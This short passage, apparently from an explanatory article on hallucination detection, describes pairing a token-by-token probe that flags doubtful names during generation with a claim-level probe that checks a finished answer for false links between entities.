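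A system can also combine fast and slow methods. A token-by-token probe could flag doubtful names as the model writes, and a claim-level probe could check the finished answer for false connections between entities. The second check would come too late to prevent an error, but the system could still flag it before the reader relies on it.
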